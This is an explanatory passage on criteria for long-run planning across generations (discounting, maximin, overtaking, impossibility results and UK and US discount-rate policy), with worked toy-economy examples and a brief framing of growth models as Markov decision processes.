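# Maximin, discounting and sustainability as objectives for long-run planning, including planning by AI

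## The problem of planning for many generations

Intergenerational welfare economics studies choices that affect how well off people will be far into the future. A nation makes such a choice when it decides how much of its income to save or how fast to burn its oil. If the living consume less and invest more in machines, schools or standing forest, their descendants can have more. Economists and philosophers usually study these choices by imagining a single planner who chooses for all generations. The planner may represent a government, a family line that leaves bequests or, in some recent work, an AI system.

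The planner inherits stocks of capital and perhaps of natural resources. At each date it divides output between consumption and investment. A complete plan of these choices determines a welfare level for each generation, and the sequence of these levels, u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, is called a utility stream. The inherited stocks and the technology determine which streams are feasible. A criterion is a rule that ranks streams, and the planner looks for the feasible stream that ranks highest.

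The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey gave the problem its modern form in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He asked how much of its income a nation should save, and answered by adding up utility over all time without discounting later dates. He made strong assumptions. The community lasts forever, its population and tastes stay constant, and its only inventions are those that accumulation itself brings about. No war or earthquake ever destroys its capital, and no later generation selfishly consumes the savings of an earlier one. Few economists took notice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the Depression soon turned economists to short-run problems, above all unemployment, and interest revived only after the Second World War, when newly independent countries began to plan their development.

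The philosopher John Rawls offered a different starting point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which judges social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. Applied across generations, this becomes maximin, which ranks utility streams by the utility of their worst-off generation. Rawls declined to apply maximin to saving in that simple way and proposed a separate savings principle. In 1974, the economist Robert Solow did apply it, to an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource.

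Ramsey used an infinite time horizon, and most later authors have done the same. A finite horizon doesn't remove the need to consider the distant future, because a planner who stops at year T must still decide what stocks to leave behind in case the world goes on, and has no basis for that decision without a view of the years after T. Most authors also assume one representative person at each date, so that a period can stand for either a year or a generation. They make that person's utility depend only on consumption.

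### Three model economies

In the 1960s, the economist Tjalling Koopmans warned against settling on a criterion by ethical argument alone before looking at the economics. He argued that a principle that sounds unobjectionable may turn out to have no best plan in some economies, or a best plan that nobody would accept. Economists therefore test criteria on small model economies, mainly three of them.

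In the one-sector model a single good serves as both capital and consumption, and extra capital adds less and less output:

Kₜ₊₁ = f(Kₜ) − Cₜ

Here Kₜ is the stock that generation t inherits, f(Kₜ) is everything available to it (new output plus what remains of the old stock), and Cₜ is what it consumes. The next generation inherits the rest. Because returns diminish, one level of the stock, which economists call the golden rule, supports the highest constant consumption. Beyond that level, maintaining an extra unit of capital uses more output than the unit produces.

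A simple example illustrates the choice. Let f(K) = 4√K, let utility equal consumption, and let generation 0 inherit a stock of 1, so that it has 4 units to divide. Suppose every later generation maintains the stock it receives.

| What generation 0 does | Stock it leaves | Its own consumption | Consumption of each later generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the stock down | 0.5 | 3.50 | 2.33 |
| Maintains the stock | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
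| Builds the stock up | 2 | 2.00 | 3.66 |
| Saves everything | 4 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The golden-rule stock in this economy is 4. All four streams are feasible, and a planner needs a criterion to decide which is best.

The constant-returns model drops the diminishing returns. Economists call it the AK model, because they often write output as a constant A times capital K. With a rate of return μ it reads:

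Kₜ₊₁ = (1 + μ)Kₜ − Cₜ

Capital here has to include every kind, such as skills, knowledge and ecosystems. With a stock of 100 and a return of 5 percent, people can consume 5 every year forever. If they instead start by consuming 3 and investing 2, capital and consumption both grow by 2 percent a year, and consumption passes 5 in the twenty-seventh year. There is no golden-rule level of capital beyond which adding more stops raising the consumption that can be sustained, so the gap between a society that saves and one that does not keeps widening.

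The third economy needs an exhaustible resource as well as capital. Authors mostly write it in continuous time:

dK/dt = F(K, R) − C, where total use of R over all time cannot exceed the initial deposit M₀

R is the rate at which the economy uses up the resource. Mitra, Asheim and colleagues (2012) point out in *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model* that the resource need not be oil or gas, since the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide without serious climate change is also exhaustible in the very long run. Unlike the other two models, this one raises the question of whether consumption can stay above some positive level forever when production always needs some of the resource and the resource only shrinks.

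Whether a positive level of consumption can last indefinitely depends on how well capital can replace the resource. Solow used the Cobb–Douglas form, F = KᵃRᵇ, where a and b measure how strongly output responds to capital and to the resource, because the answer is already clear in the other cases. If substitution is easier, the economy can produce without the resource and the problem disappears. If it is harder, output per unit of resource has a ceiling, so a finite deposit yields only a finite total output and no positive level of consumption can last. In the Cobb–Douglas case, Solow found that the answer depends on whether a exceeds b.

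In the most pessimistic version of this economy, nothing is produced and people live off a fixed stock, a "cake" that neither grows nor spoils. Every feasible consumption stream then tends towards zero, and dividing the cake equally among infinitely many generations would leave each with nothing.

### The same problem as a Markov decision process

Researchers in AI and operations research model sequential choices more generally as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, rewards R(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

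The growth models fit this form directly. In the one-sector economy, the state is the capital stock, the action is the amount consumed, the reward is the utility of that consumption, and the next state is f(K) − C with probability one. In the resource economy, the state is the capital stock and the remaining deposit. P can also represent risk. If each period has a one-in-ten chance of a drought that destroys half the capital, each action has two possible next states, and a plan determines a probability distribution over utility streams rather than a single stream.

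Textbooks usually add a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight on reward each period, and set the planner's objective as maximizing the expected discounted sum of rewards. This already chooses a criterion for ranking streams of reward. The four parts listed above describe only what can happen and how well off each generation would be, so a planner could instead rank the resulting streams by maximin or any other criterion.

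### Pareto and anonymity

Two requirements on a criterion seem hard to reject. The first, Pareto, is that one stream is better than another if it gives some generation more welfare and no generation less, so the criterion must take everyone's welfare into account. The second, anonymity, is that two streams are equally good if they differ only in that two generations have swapped places, so the criterion can't favour anyone for their date of birth.

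The Pareto criterion cannot rank the plans in the toy economy's table, since each is better than the others for at least one generation. It does rank plans in some other cases. For example, a society that inherits a stock of 9 can maintain it and consume 3 forever, but every generation is better off if the first consumes 8, letting the stock fall to 4, and each later generation consumes 4.

Anonymity applies even to streams the planner can't produce. The plan that builds up the stock gives the stream 2, 3.66, 3.66 and so on, and anonymity requires that 3.66, 2, 3.66, 3.66 and so on count as equally good. But no planner who starts with a stock of 1 can deliver the second stream, because generation 0 would have consumed the investment on which generation 2 depends. Since capital is productive only forward in time, people can help later generations but can't be helped by them. Equal treatment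 in the criterion therefore need not lead to equal outcomes in the plan.

With infinitely many generations, both requirements need more careful wording. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) gives the usual formal versions. Finite anonymity requires that W(x) = W(xπ), where W(x) is the score of a stream x and π is any reshuffling that moves only finitely many generations. Extending this condition to all infinite reshufflings would conflict with Pareto. For example, raising the first entry of the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... to 1 gives a stream that is better by Pareto. But both streams contain infinitely many zeros and infinitely many ones, so an infinite reshuffling turns one into the other, and a criterion that ignored such reshufflings would have to rank them equally.

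Strong Pareto, the version above, requires a strict preference when at least one generation gains and none loses. Weak Pareto requires it only when every generation gains. Maximin satisfies finite anonymity but fails strong Pareto. For example, it ranks the streams 3, 3, 3, … and 3, 4, 4, … as equal because the worst-off generation gets 3 in both. Discounted sums satisfy strong Pareto but fail finite anonymity, because swapping an early and a late generation changes the total.

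According to Asheim's *Intergenerational Equity* (2010), no explicitly defined criterion can rank every pair of streams while treating generations equally and being sensitive to each one. A conflict can remain even if sensitivity is reduced to weak Pareto. Dubey and Mitra showed in 2011 that a numerical score can satisfy finite anonymity and weak Pareto only if the possible utility levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest member. A scale of a hundred grades passes this test, but a continuous scale does not. Dubey and Laguzzi proved that the same boundary holds for a slightly stronger Pareto condition, under which a stream is better if it is nowhere worse and strictly better for all but finitely many generations. They also proved that on scales that fail the test, any complete ranking with both properties is non-constructive, meaning that a proof may show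 that one exists, but no formula produces it.

### Maximin and the worst-case rule

Decision theorists also use the word "maximin" for a rule for choice under uncertainty, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This report calls that rule the worst-case rule and uses "maximin" only for the criterion applied to generations. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the equity criterion and the rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and set out to defend the equity criterion without appealing to the other.

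A planner can be egalitarian about generations without being pessimistic about risk, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose ten generations depend on the choice between two policies. Under the steady policy, generation 0 certainly gets 2 and the other nine certainly get 5. Under the gamble, a fair coin decides whether all ten get 6 or all ten get 1. A planner who cares about the worst-off generation and is neutral about risk chooses the gamble, because the worst-off generation gets an expected 3.5 under the gamble and 2 under the steady policy. A planner who cares about the average across generations and applies the worst-case rule to risk chooses the steady policy, because the average is 4.7 under that policy and 1 under the gamble if the coin falls badly.

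There is a formal bridge between the two rules, which may help explain why people confuse them. Ha-Huy (2019), in *A tale of two Rawlsian criteria*, considers a planner who does not know what weights to put on the different generations, regards every set of positive weights that sum to one as possible, and evaluates each stream by the weights least favourable to it. The least favourable weights pile up on the worst-off generation, so the value of the stream comes out as

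inf over all weights π of Σ πₜuₜ = inf over all t of uₜ

where "inf" is the lowest value, or the limit that the values approach from above. The right-hand side is maximin. But this planner applies the worst-case rule to ethical weights. It knows exactly what each plan will bring, and the result gives no guidance about droughts or coin tosses.

### Poverty traps and lock-in

A poverty trap is a low level of capital and welfare that a society never leaves. Two quite different things can hold it there.

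In the toy economy, let generation 0 inherit a stock of only 0.01. It has 0.40 to divide between consumption and the stock it leaves. If it maintains the stock, it consumes 0.39, as does everyone after it. Suppose first that people need 0.39 to stay alive. Then no generation can add to the stock, which stays at 0.01 forever whatever criterion the planner uses. Technology causes this trap, if bodily needs count as part of technology. Ha-Huy mentions a harsher case, in which the stock regenerates so poorly that it runs down to zero on every feasible path.

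Now suppose that people can live on less. If generation 0 consumed 0.20 and passed on the other 0.20, every later generation could have 1.59, about four times as much as before. A maximin planner rejects this path because it leaves generation 0 with 0.20, when the worst-off generation could have had 0.39. The society therefore consumes 0.39 forever, as in the first case, but now because of the planner's criterion, and a planner with a different one could start saving immediately. More generally, HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains that saving by the worst-off generation is a pure loss under maximin, since gains to better-off generations don't count.

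Lock-in means entering a state, good or bad, that no later decision can leave. In a Markov decision process, the planner enters a set of states from which every available action leads back into the same set. In the resource economy, a generation that burns the whole deposit locks its successors in, because production cannot run without the resource. Eradicating a disease that survives nowhere else is a good form of lock-in. A society in a trap made by its criterion is not locked in, because it could still choose to grow at any date. A trap made by technology does rule out escape, but a society may have started in it, in which case no decision removed its options. Such a trap is also lock-in when a society that once had better options runs its stocks down past the point of recovery.

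## Adding up welfare across generations, with and without discounting

Economists most often rank utility streams by their discounted sum. If generation t has utility uₜ and the discount factor is β, the score of a stream is

W = u₀ + βu₁ + β²u₂ + β³u₃ + …

Authors often state the discount factor as a yearly utility discount rate δ, where β = 1/(1 + δ) for each year. Small differences in δ have large effects over long periods. A unit of utility 100 years from now has a weight of 0.37 if δ is 1 percent and 0.05 if δ is 3 percent. For a unit 500 years from now, the weights are 0.007 and less than one in two million.

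The toy economy of the previous section, with a starting stock of 1 and utility equal to consumption, illustrates how much depends on this one number. If a generation lasts 30 years, the four plans have these discounted sums:

| What generation 0 does | Its consumption, then everyone else's | δ = 3% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the stock down | 3.50, then 2.33 | 5.13 | 10.19 | 17.93 |
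| Maintains the stock | 3.00, then 3.00 | 5.10 | 11.62 | 21.59 |
| Builds the stock up | 2.00, then 3.66 | 4.56 | 12.51 | 24.66 |
| Saves everything | 0.00, then 4.00 | 2.80 | 11.50 | 24.78 |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, the best of the four plans leaves all later generations poorer than they need be, while at 0.5 percent the best plan leaves generation 0 with nothing. This second result is extreme partly because utility here equals consumption, so taking the last loaf from a starving generation lowers total utility no more than taking one from a rich generation. The Ramsey rule corrects for this.

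### The Ramsey rule

Governments value most projects in money, so they need a discount rate for consumption, which is different from the rate for utility. Suppose the planner takes one small unit of consumption from year t, invests it, and delivers 1 + r units in year t + 1. The loss is u′(Cₜ), where u′ is marginal utility, the extra utility that a little more consumption brings. The gain, discounted back to year t, is (1 + r)u′(Cₜ₊₁)/(1 + δ). The project just breaks even when the two are equal:

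1 + r = (1 + δ) × u′(Cₜ) / u′(Cₜ₊₁)

Applied economists usually assume that marginal utility is C⁻ᶯ, where η is a constant. If consumption grows at rate g, the right-hand side becomes (1 + δ)(1 + g)ᶯ, and for small rates this gives the Ramsey rule:

r ≈ δ + ηg

Here r is the consumption discount rate, and δ is the utility discount rate, often called the rate of pure time preference. The term ηg accounts for later people being richer if the economy grows. η measures how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer, and so how averse the planner is to inequality. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

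A planner can therefore discount money heavily without caring less about people because they are born later. With δ at zero, η at 2 and growth of 2 percent a year, the consumption discount rate is 4 percent, entirely because later people are richer. If the economy instead shrinks by 2 percent a year, the same planner's discount rate is minus 4 percent, because later people are poorer and an extra pound is worth more to them.

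The rule also determines how fast an economy should grow. In the constant-returns model, the planner invests until r equals the rate of return μ, so consumption grows at about (μ − δ)/η. With μ at 5 percent, δ at 1 percent and η at 2, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and people start by consuming 3 and investing 2. If δ is 7 percent, the planner chooses a path on which consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year towards zero, although the society could have kept it constant forever. In the resource economy, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1974 that under discounted utilitarianism any constant positive δ eventually drives consumption towards zero, even where capital could replace the resource well enough to sustain consumption.

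### Arguments for discounting

Tjalling Koopmans gave the best-known formal argument, in papers from 1960 and 1972. He did not assume that the planner is impatient. He assumed that the planner has a complete ranking of consumption streams, and that the ranking is continuous, so that very small changes in consumption never cause a jump in how good a stream is. He added three further conditions:

- *Sensitivity*: what the first generation gets makes a difference.
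- *Independence*: when two streams give some generations the same consumption, the ranking of the two does not depend on what that shared amount is.
- *Stationarity*: if two streams start with the same first generation, dropping that generation and moving everyone else one place forward leaves the ranking unchanged.

Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the planner ranks streams by a discounted sum with a constant factor β below 1. Independence means that the planner can score a stream by adding up a separate function for each date. Stationarity means that each date's function is the previous date's function multiplied by β. β must be below 1 because otherwise a small equal gain to every generation would add an infinite amount to the score, which would violate continuity.

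Anyone who rejects discounting therefore has to reject one of these conditions. Independence is an obvious candidate. Under it, the trade-off between generations 5 and 6 can't depend on whether everyone else is rich or destitute, and a planner who cares about inequality may well want it to. The argument for impatience also depends on continuity, though that condition looks like a technicality.

A more practical argument for discounting is that without it there may be no best plan. Suppose the cake that neither grows nor spoils has size 1, and utility is the square root of consumption. Sharing the cake equally among n generations gives a total utility of √n. A planner who doesn't discount can therefore always do better by including more generations, but in the limit nobody gets anything. With a discount factor of 0.9 per generation, the best plan is for generation 0 to eat 19 percent of the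 cake and each later generation to eat 19 percent of what remains. Discounting doesn't always solve the problem, though. If capital earns 5 percent, utility equals consumption and δ is 3 percent, waiting another year to consume always raises total discounted utility, so there is no best plan.

The case for discounting often also includes time consistency. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, note that a planner who applies the same discount function at every date is time-consistent only if the weights fall by a constant factor each period. This supports a constant factor but not a factor below 1, because on a finite horizon a planner who gives every generation equal weight is also time-consistent.

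### Whose patience should the planner adopt?

If living people discount the future, perhaps a government that represents them should too. Economists including Eckstein, Bain and Marglin held that policy should reflect only the preferences of people now alive. But people differ in how patient they are, and averaging their preferences doesn't produce a constant discount factor. Suppose two citizens have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and the planner averages their preferences equally. The next period gets a weight of 0.7. With a constant factor, the period after that would get 0.7², or 0.49, but the average of the citizens' own weights, 0.81 and 0.25, is 0.53. Economists have also shown that a planner who uses a constant factor and always respects the unanimous wishes of the living must, except in special cases, adopt one citizen's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

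Feng and Ke avoid this result by counting the preferences of people not yet born. In their model, every generation has the same number of people, who live for one period. Each person cares about consumption in their own period and, at a discount, in later periods. Each has one child, who inherits their tastes and patience. The planner must prefer one plan to another whenever everyone in the present and all future generations does, must give each of these people some weight, and must use a constant discount factor.

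Their main theorem is that such a planner has to be more patient than the most patient individual. Each person has a long-run discount factor, which is the factor they apply between two neighbouring periods in the distant future. A planner whose factor is above the highest of these meets all the requirements. If the planner's factor is below the highest, then on a long enough horizon there are two plans that the planner ranks in the opposite order to everyone in every generation. The theorem assumes that nobody is more impatient about distant periods than about near ones, and that people's tastes differ enough that no one's utility function is a weighted combination of the others'.

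The reason is easiest to see when each person i has a constant factor βᵢ. Let λᵢ be the planner's weight on person i today and wᵢ the weight on that person's child. The planner's concern for person i's tastes in the next period comes partly from the parent, who discounts that period, and partly from the child, who lives in it and doesn't:

λᵢβ = λᵢβᵢ + wᵢ

Because wᵢ is positive, β must be larger than βᵢ. If tastes differ enough, this holds separately for every i, so the planner must be more patient than even the most patient person. If everyone has the same tastes, patient and impatient families can offset each other, and on a finite horizon the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient person. Feng and Ke show that even slight differences in taste are generally enough to restore the stricter requirement, and on an infinite horizon it applies even when tastes are identical.

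This result sets only a lower limit on the planner's patience. If the most patient people discount at 4 percent in the long run, a planner may discount at 3.9 percent. But if even one citizen doesn't discount the distant future at all, every positive utility discount rate fails on a long enough finite horizon. Feng and Ke think the result may justify the near-zero rate in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. William Nordhaus had objected that Stern's call for strong immediate action isn't justified at a market rate.

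### Arguments against discounting

Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. He was objecting to discounting utility, and had no objection to valuing a pound less when richer people receive it. The philosopher Derek Parfit later compared discounting over time with discounting over distance. Nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts by some percentage for each yard of distance, and he thought a rate per year was no better justified. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, calculated that even at a rate as low as 1 percent a year, Tutankhamun should have valued one day of his own life above the entire lives of everyone alive today.

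Andreas Mogensen argued in 2019 that common-sense morality allows people to favour those more closely related to them, and that a society may therefore give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before. This gives living people a reason to discount, but it is harder to see why it should apply to a planner who is meant to choose for all generations and is related to none of them.

In *Sustainable development*, the economist Graciela Chichilnisky (2010) makes a more formal objection to discounting. She calls a criterion a "dictatorship of the present" if it disregards the utility of all generations from some point on. The discounted sum meets this definition even though it gives every generation some positive weight, because whenever it ranks one stream of utility strictly above another, there is some date, which depends on the two streams, after which no change to either stream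 can reverse the ranking.

Suppose utility ranges from 0 to 1, and two plans both give 0.5 every year until year N, except that plan A gives 0.51 in year 0. From year N on, plan A gives 0 and plan B gives 1, forever. A planner with a discount rate of 3 percent chooses plan A if N is 276 or later. At 1 percent, the threshold is year 927. A lower rate makes the threshold later, but there is one for any positive rate. The argument assumes that utility has an upper bound, since otherwise gains in the far future could grow faster than the weights shrink.

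### Comparing streams without a discount factor

With β equal to 1, the sum of utilities is infinite for most streams of interest, so a planner can't compare totals. Ramsey instead supposed a highest attainable level of utility, which he called bliss, and minimized the total shortfall from it. In the toy economy bliss is 4, the consumption that the golden-rule stock supports. The plan that saves everything has a total shortfall of 4, all of it borne by generation 0. The other three plans fall short in every generation, and their total shortfalls are infinite. Ramsey's criterion therefore ranks saving everything first but can't rank the other three, although maintaining the stock looks clearly better than running it down.

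Economists in the 1960s developed the overtaking criterion to rank more streams. It ranks one stream above another if the first stream's running total stays higher from some date on. For example, saving everything gives (0, 4, 4, …), while building the stock up gives (2, 3.66, 3.66, …). The plan that saves everything starts 2 units behind and gains about 0.34 with each later generation, so it is ahead from generation 6 onwards. The criterion ranks all four plans, and the more generation 0 saves, the higher the plan ranks.

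Some pairs remain out of reach. Take these two streams:

x = 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

y = 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

After one generation x is ahead by 1, after two it is behind by 1, after three it is ahead by 1 again, and so on forever, so neither overtakes the other. Chichilnisky also objects on practical grounds that no numerical score can represent the overtaking ranking, so the criterion doesn't yield the shadow prices that cost-benefit analysts use to value goods with no useful market price.

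The long-run average ranks streams by the limit of total utility divided by the number of generations. A planner who uses it is indifferent between 4 forever and a million generations at 0 followed by 4 forever, because no finite number of generations affects the limit. Chichilnisky calls this a dictatorship of the future. The limit may also not exist. If one generation gets 1, the next two get 0, the next four get 1, the next eight get 0 and so on, the running average keeps moving between about one third and two thirds.

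### What no criterion can do

Better definitions alone would not close these gaps. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking of infinite utility streams can satisfy strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity together. Continuity here applies to two sequences of streams that each approach a limit stream, with the largest difference from the limit in any generation's utility shrinking to zero. If every stream in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the first limit must be at least as good as the second.

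Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if the planner gives up continuity. Their proof uses only two utility levels, 0 and 1.

We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and assign one to each generation. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which every generation with a fraction below r gets 1 and the others get 0. Let y(r) be the same stream with one generation raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) scores higher than x(r), so there is a gap between the two scores.

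For any number s larger than r, infinitely many generations have fractions between r and s, and they get 1 in x(s) but 0 in x(r). So x(s) must score higher than y(r), even though y(r) has one more winner than x(r). If that extra winner gets 0 in x(s), the planner can swap its 0 with the 1 of one of those infinitely many generations. By anonymity the swap leaves the score of x(s) unchanged, and strong Pareto then gives the result. The gap for r therefore lies entirely below the gap for s. Since the gaps don't overlap, each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers r than fractions, so no numerical score can have a separate gap for every r.

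In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a complete ranking without a score exists. One can start with an incomplete criterion that satisfies both requirements and fill in the missing comparisons until none is left. The proof that this process can finish uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, so it doesn't show how to construct the ranking. William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that no such ranking can be constructed. Zame proved that any such ranking would yield a set of numbers with no well-defined length, and Lauwers proved that it would yield a "non-Ramsey set", an object from the branch of combinatorics named after Frank Ramsey. Mathematicians can't define either kind of set by ordinary constructive methods.

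### Accepting an incomplete ranking

All these results concern infinitely many generations. With finitely many, the undiscounted sum is complete, continuous and anonymous, and it satisfies strong Pareto. One response to the infinite case is to keep as much of the undiscounted sum as possible and leave some streams unranked. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, the philosophers Goodman and Lederman (2024) ask how much can be kept.

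They replace finite anonymity with what they call permutation invariance. If one stream is at least as good as another, this must remain true when the same reshuffling of people, finite or infinite, is applied to both. The condition rules out one common version of overtaking, which ranks a stream at least as high as another if, from some point on, its running total is never lower. That version ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the first stream's running total is always at least as high. Swapping each pair of neighbours changes only the order of people, but it turns each stream into the other and so reverses the ranking, which permutation invariance forbids.

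Permutation invariance and strong Pareto are enough to rule out a complete ranking. Goodman and Lederman credit the following proof to the philosopher Amanda Askell. Let stream w give 1 to every third generation starting with generation 0, and let v give 1 to every third generation starting with generation 1. Everyone else gets 0. A reshuffling turns w into v and v into w, so if the planner can compare them, they must be equally good. Now take one generation's unit away from w. Infinitely many generations still have 1, so the same reasoning makes the reduced stream equal to v as well. The reduced stream is then as good as w, which contradicts strong Pareto.

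Goodman and Lederman's own theorem covers streams that each contain only finitely many different utility levels. It identifies a ranking that compares every pair of streams that any ranking can compare while satisfying strong Pareto, permutation invariance and a mixing condition. The mixing condition requires that combining two streams with a third in equal proportions never reverses their ranking. They acknowledge that this excludes some egalitarian views. Under the ranking they identify, stream x is at least as good as stream y if only finitely many generations do worse under x and the total gains are at least as large as the total losses. Infinitely many gainers always outweigh finitely many losers. If infinitely many generations gain and infinitely many lose, the planner can't compare the two streams.

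This ranking orders all four plans in the toy economy, because every comparison between them sets generation 0 against everyone else. Saving everything comes first. The ranking is incomplete, since it doesn't cover a policy that alternately helps and harms later generations forever. But for many growth problems, incompleteness is less of a worry than how much the first generation would have to sacrifice.

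### Treating infinity as a very large number

Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, question modelling generations as an infinite sequence. Human history will be very long but finite, and they cite Asheim's estimate that about ten million people could live in the future for every person alive now. They therefore model the infinite case as the limit of larger and larger finite populations. Each generation then has a negligible share of the total, just as a single point has no length.

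Khan and Stinchcombe's planner considers only the share of generations at each level of utility. The planner averages a function of utility that rises more slowly at higher levels, so inequality between generations lowers the score. Any reordering of generations leaves the shares unchanged, so the ranking is patient. It also responds to improvements if they reach more than a negligible share of generations. In the standard examples of conflict between patience and the Pareto principle, only a negligible share of generations gains. They argue that this is why the conflict need not concern a planner.

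They add a stricter equity condition to their earlier work because patience alone is a weak requirement. Suppose the discount factor approaches 1 but the horizon grows faster. In the limit, moving a benefit by one generation makes no difference, so the planner counts as patient, yet almost all the weight still falls on the early part of history. The stricter condition also requires the planner to be indifferent to swapping the first and second halves of history. In their models, when people can irreversibly harm later generations, only sustainable policies are optimal under this condition. Discounted utilitarianism recommends different policies at any degree of discounting.

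This criterion has much the same drawback as the long-run average. Even the first thousand generations make up a negligible share of all generations, so their suffering doesn't lower the score. Khan and Stinchcombe's model makes this sound less strange, since a small loss to a ten-millionth of humanity is small. But the criterion also doesn't penalize a planner who lets the living starve for the sake of their descendants.

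### What experts recommend and governments use

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed over 200 experts on discounting for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The experts recommended a median risk-free consumption discount rate of 2 percent, and more than three quarters found that rate acceptable. For the rate of pure time preference, the most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5 percent. Most didn't use the simple Ramsey rule to arrive at their overall rate. The same team later surveyed philosophers, and the title of their 2023 paper states the main finding: *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

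Two members of that team have since shaped official policy in the UK. After several stakeholders raised concerns about discounting, HM Treasury commissioned an independent review of the discount rate in its appraisal manual, the Green Book, and published it as the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). The old rate of 3.5 percent came from the Ramsey rule. It was the sum of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 2 percent for growth (an η of 1 times growth of 2 percent), and 1 percent for catastrophic risk.

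Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, lowered expected growth to 1.5 percent and raised η to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5 percent because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable:

0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

They weighed this against government bond yields, foreign guidelines and their own survey of stakeholders, and settled on a risk-free rate of 2 percent. They then added 1 percentage point because the benefits of most public projects are largest when the economy is doing well. Their survey respondents strongly favoured rates that fall as the time horizon lengthens. Freeman and Groom recommend this too, mainly because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in the long run.

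In the November 2026 Budget, the government cut the headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. According to University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The table compares the previous schedule, as HM Treasury described it, with the one the review recommended. Apart from the headline rate, the schedule that ministers adopted may differ from the recommended one.

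| Years from now | Previous UK rate | Recommended, standard projects | Recommended, social insurance projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Present value of £1 in year 100 | 5p | 8p | 34p |

Social insurance projects, such as preparations for a pandemic, are those that pay off most when society is in serious trouble. Freeman and Groom do not recommend any discount rate for effects more than 125 years away, because small errors in the rate compound too much over such periods. They want analysts to work out the effects on welfare explicitly instead. They also propose dropping the old test in which analysts of very long projects repeated the calculation with pure time preference set to zero. Officials would publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness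 between generations separately from the present value.

In the United States, the position in 2026 is less clear. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) set a risk-free rate of 2.0 percent and a default risk premium of 1.1 percent for public investments, or 3.1 percent in total. In April 2026, the consultancy Michael Baker International (2026) told applicants for federal disaster-resilience grants that their rate was back at 7 percent after changes at OMB in 2025, but OMB's website still lists the 2023 version of the circular. The new rates that OMB (2026) published in March don't settle the matter, because they apply to leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, not to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. A dollar of benefit in 100 years is worth almost five cents today at a constant 3.1 percent, and about a tenth of a cent at 7 percent.

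## Maximin: the highest level of welfare that can be sustained

A maximin planner looks only at the worst-off generation, whereas a planner who adds up utilities will accept a loss to one generation in return for a large enough gain to another. The best a maximin planner can achieve depends on the stocks of assets the society owns today. *Sustainability of an economy relying on two reproducible assets* (Cairns, Del Campo and Martinet, 2019) defines the maximin value of a set of stocks as the highest level of utility that a society can sustain forever from them. In symbols, m(X) is the largest number u for which some feasible plan, starting from the stocks X, gives every generation at least u.

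In the toy economy, where f(K) = 4√K, a stock of 1 has a maximin value of 3, because the stock would eventually run out if every generation took more. The maximin value is 3.66 for a stock of 2, and 4 for the golden-rule stock of 4 or any larger stock.

The maximin stream from a stock of 1 is perfectly equal, although equality isn't the planner's aim. Solow thought of maximin as a series of transfers that starts from any plan and repeatedly raises whichever generation is worst off at the expense of better-off ones. If nothing obstructs the transfers, they stop only when every generation has the same utility. Economists call a maximin path regular when utility can be spread evenly in this way without waste.

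### Why utility is constant on a regular path

In *An Environmental-Economic Measure of Sustainable Development*, Cairns and Martinet (2013) give a proof that does not depend on a particular model of the economy. They track current utility together with the maximin value m, which changes as people build up or use up their stocks.

Utility today cannot be above m while m is rising. If it were, the present generation would get more than today's m and its successors could too, but m is defined as the most that every generation can have.

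Now suppose that people can always give up a little utility to make m rise a little faster, or the reverse. If utility were above m while m stayed constant, they could invest part of the excess and reach the impossible combination of utility above m and a rising m. If utility equalled m while m was rising, they could reach the same combination by consuming part of the investment. On a maximin path, utility can't be below m and m can't fall, so utility must equal m at every date and m must stay constant.

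### Solow's economy

In the toy economy the planner only has to maintain the stock, but that isn't possible when production uses up an exhaustible resource. Solow's economy has a constant population, no technical progress and capital that never wears out. Output is again KᵃRᵇ, where K is capital, R is resource use and a is greater than b.

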